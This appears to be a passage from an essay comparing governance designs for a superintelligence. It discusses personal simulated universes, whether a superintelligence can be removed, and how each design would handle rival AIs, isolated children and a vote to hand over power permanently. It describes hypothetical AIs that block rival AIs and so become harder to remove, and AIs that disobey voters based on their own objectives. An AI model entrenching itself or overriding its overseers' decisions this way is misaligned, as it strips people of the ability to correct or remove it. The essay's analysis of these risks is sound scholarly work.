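Small experiments have tried parts of this by letting the public influence AI companies' rules for their models, though the companies kept the final say. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and Anthropic had about 1,000 people write principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less bias and performed just as well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about its rules and changed some of them, but it rejected other proposals, such as custom political content, because of the risks.

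Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some central control is arguably compatible with preventing harm, but not with promoting flourishing. This suggests that one authority could prevent plagues and other disasters, much as Tegmark's gatekeeper prevents rival AIs, while many communities decide how to live. But someone has to stop communities from attacking each other or locking their members in. If a superintelligence does this and nobody can remove it, it still rules everyone, even though people can live in many different ways.

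### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes an extreme version of the right to leave, in which each person gets a simulated universe that adapts to her values. He argues that AI shouldn't try to combine everyone's values, because this is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. A person could be a king or a slave in her universe, undo actions she regretted, and visit other people's universes. Two people could share a universe if they agreed on its values, and either could leave through a "divorce" option.

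He assumes that researchers will have solved the problem of learning each person's values, which is a large part of the difficulty. The other people in a simulated universe might also be characters with no experiences. Someone who wanted a real marriage or a real election would still need other real people and have to compromise with them.

The greatest weakness is the plan for the real world, which Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to run while dividing resources among the universes. He counts this as an area of concern but leaves the system's security to future work, and he doesn't explain how people could remove the AI. He claims that a failure would be limited to one universe, but a failure of the AI that runs the computers could destroy every universe. He also thinks people should probably forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't feel that nothing is real, but then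 they wouldn't know there was an AI to remove. This is a custodial outcome, because each person would have almost unlimited power over her own universe but none over the world that keeps it running.

### Three disputes

The designs differ most when people want to use their freedom in ways that threaten their own freedom or someone else's. The table shows what each design would probably do in three such disputes.

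| Design | A group wants to build a second superintelligence | Parents raise children in isolation | A majority votes to hand over power for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rules | The rules allow or forbid it for everyone in advance | Allowed, unless the rules guarantee children a minimum | No effect, unless the rules allow such a vote |
| An AI unsure what people want | Asks first, but blocks it once sure that it is a mistake | Depends on whose wishes it serves | Obeys or refuses, depending on how sure it is |
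| Raising people's options | Blocks it unless the danger is very small | Intervenes to give the children more options | Refuses |
| Revocable mandate with a right to leave | Voters decide | The children may leave, if they know they can | Lends the power for one term at most |
| Personal universes | Allowed in a simulation, blocked outside | Depends on whether children get universes of their own | Each person can give up only her own universe |

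Deciding whether to let people build a second superintelligence is hard for every design because one mistake could be permanent. Suppose everyone has 100 options, and a rival AI would probably double that number but might reduce it to one. Under Heitzig and Potham's scoring, without its adjustment for changes over time, the AI would allow the project only if the chance of disaster were below about 0.5%. An AI meant to increase people's options could therefore end up controlling whether they can build other AIs.

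Blocking rivals also makes an AI harder to remove, since only another superintelligence might be able to remove it by force. Voters who want the ban should therefore insist on strong powers to dismiss the AI before they agree to it. Under stable rules, the ban would at least be public and apply to everyone, including the AI's own designers. An unsure AI offers less protection, because it might let the group go ahead if the group seemed better informed than the AI.

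The isolated children's freedom conflicts with their parents'. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a parent buying a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity, which would shape how an AI teaches her child. Such packages would give families real variety, but a parent could also choose one that teaches children nothing exists beyond the farm. A right to leave does little for a child who has never heard of anywhere else. Tegmark's dictator handles this better, because it tells every child that they may move.

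The off-switch game has only one human, so it can't settle whether the AI should defer to the parents or to the child. The options objective clearly favors the child, perhaps too strongly. Suppose isolation leaves a child with 4 options instead of 64, and ending it would cut each parent's options from 64 to 32. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the child's gain is more than seven times the parents' combined loss. But similar reasoning could justify interfering with parents who bring up a child to speak a minority language or take over the family farm. A fixed minimum would intrude less. It could ensure that every child learns to read, learns that other ways of life exist, and each year meets someone from outside who could help them leave when they grow up.

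If people vote to hand over power permanently, they get what they want now but lose the power to choose later. Heitzig and Potham analyse a similar case, in which an AI can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. If she otherwise has 100 options, the AI provides the pill only when the chance that she would take it is below about one in a million at each step. An AI with the same objective would disobey people to keep them in charge, refusing to let them vote away their power permanently if they seemed at all likely to do it.

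An AI could refuse to govern permanently even if a majority voted for it. Mill thought that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified letting them choose. The AI could still respect most of what the majority wanted, without binding their grandchildren, by governing for twenty years and then holding another vote. If it spent those years teaching people to depend on it, they would probably vote yes again. The terms of the mandate would therefore have to forbid the AI from encouraging dependence, and people who opposed the handover would need schools and newspapers that the AI didn't run.
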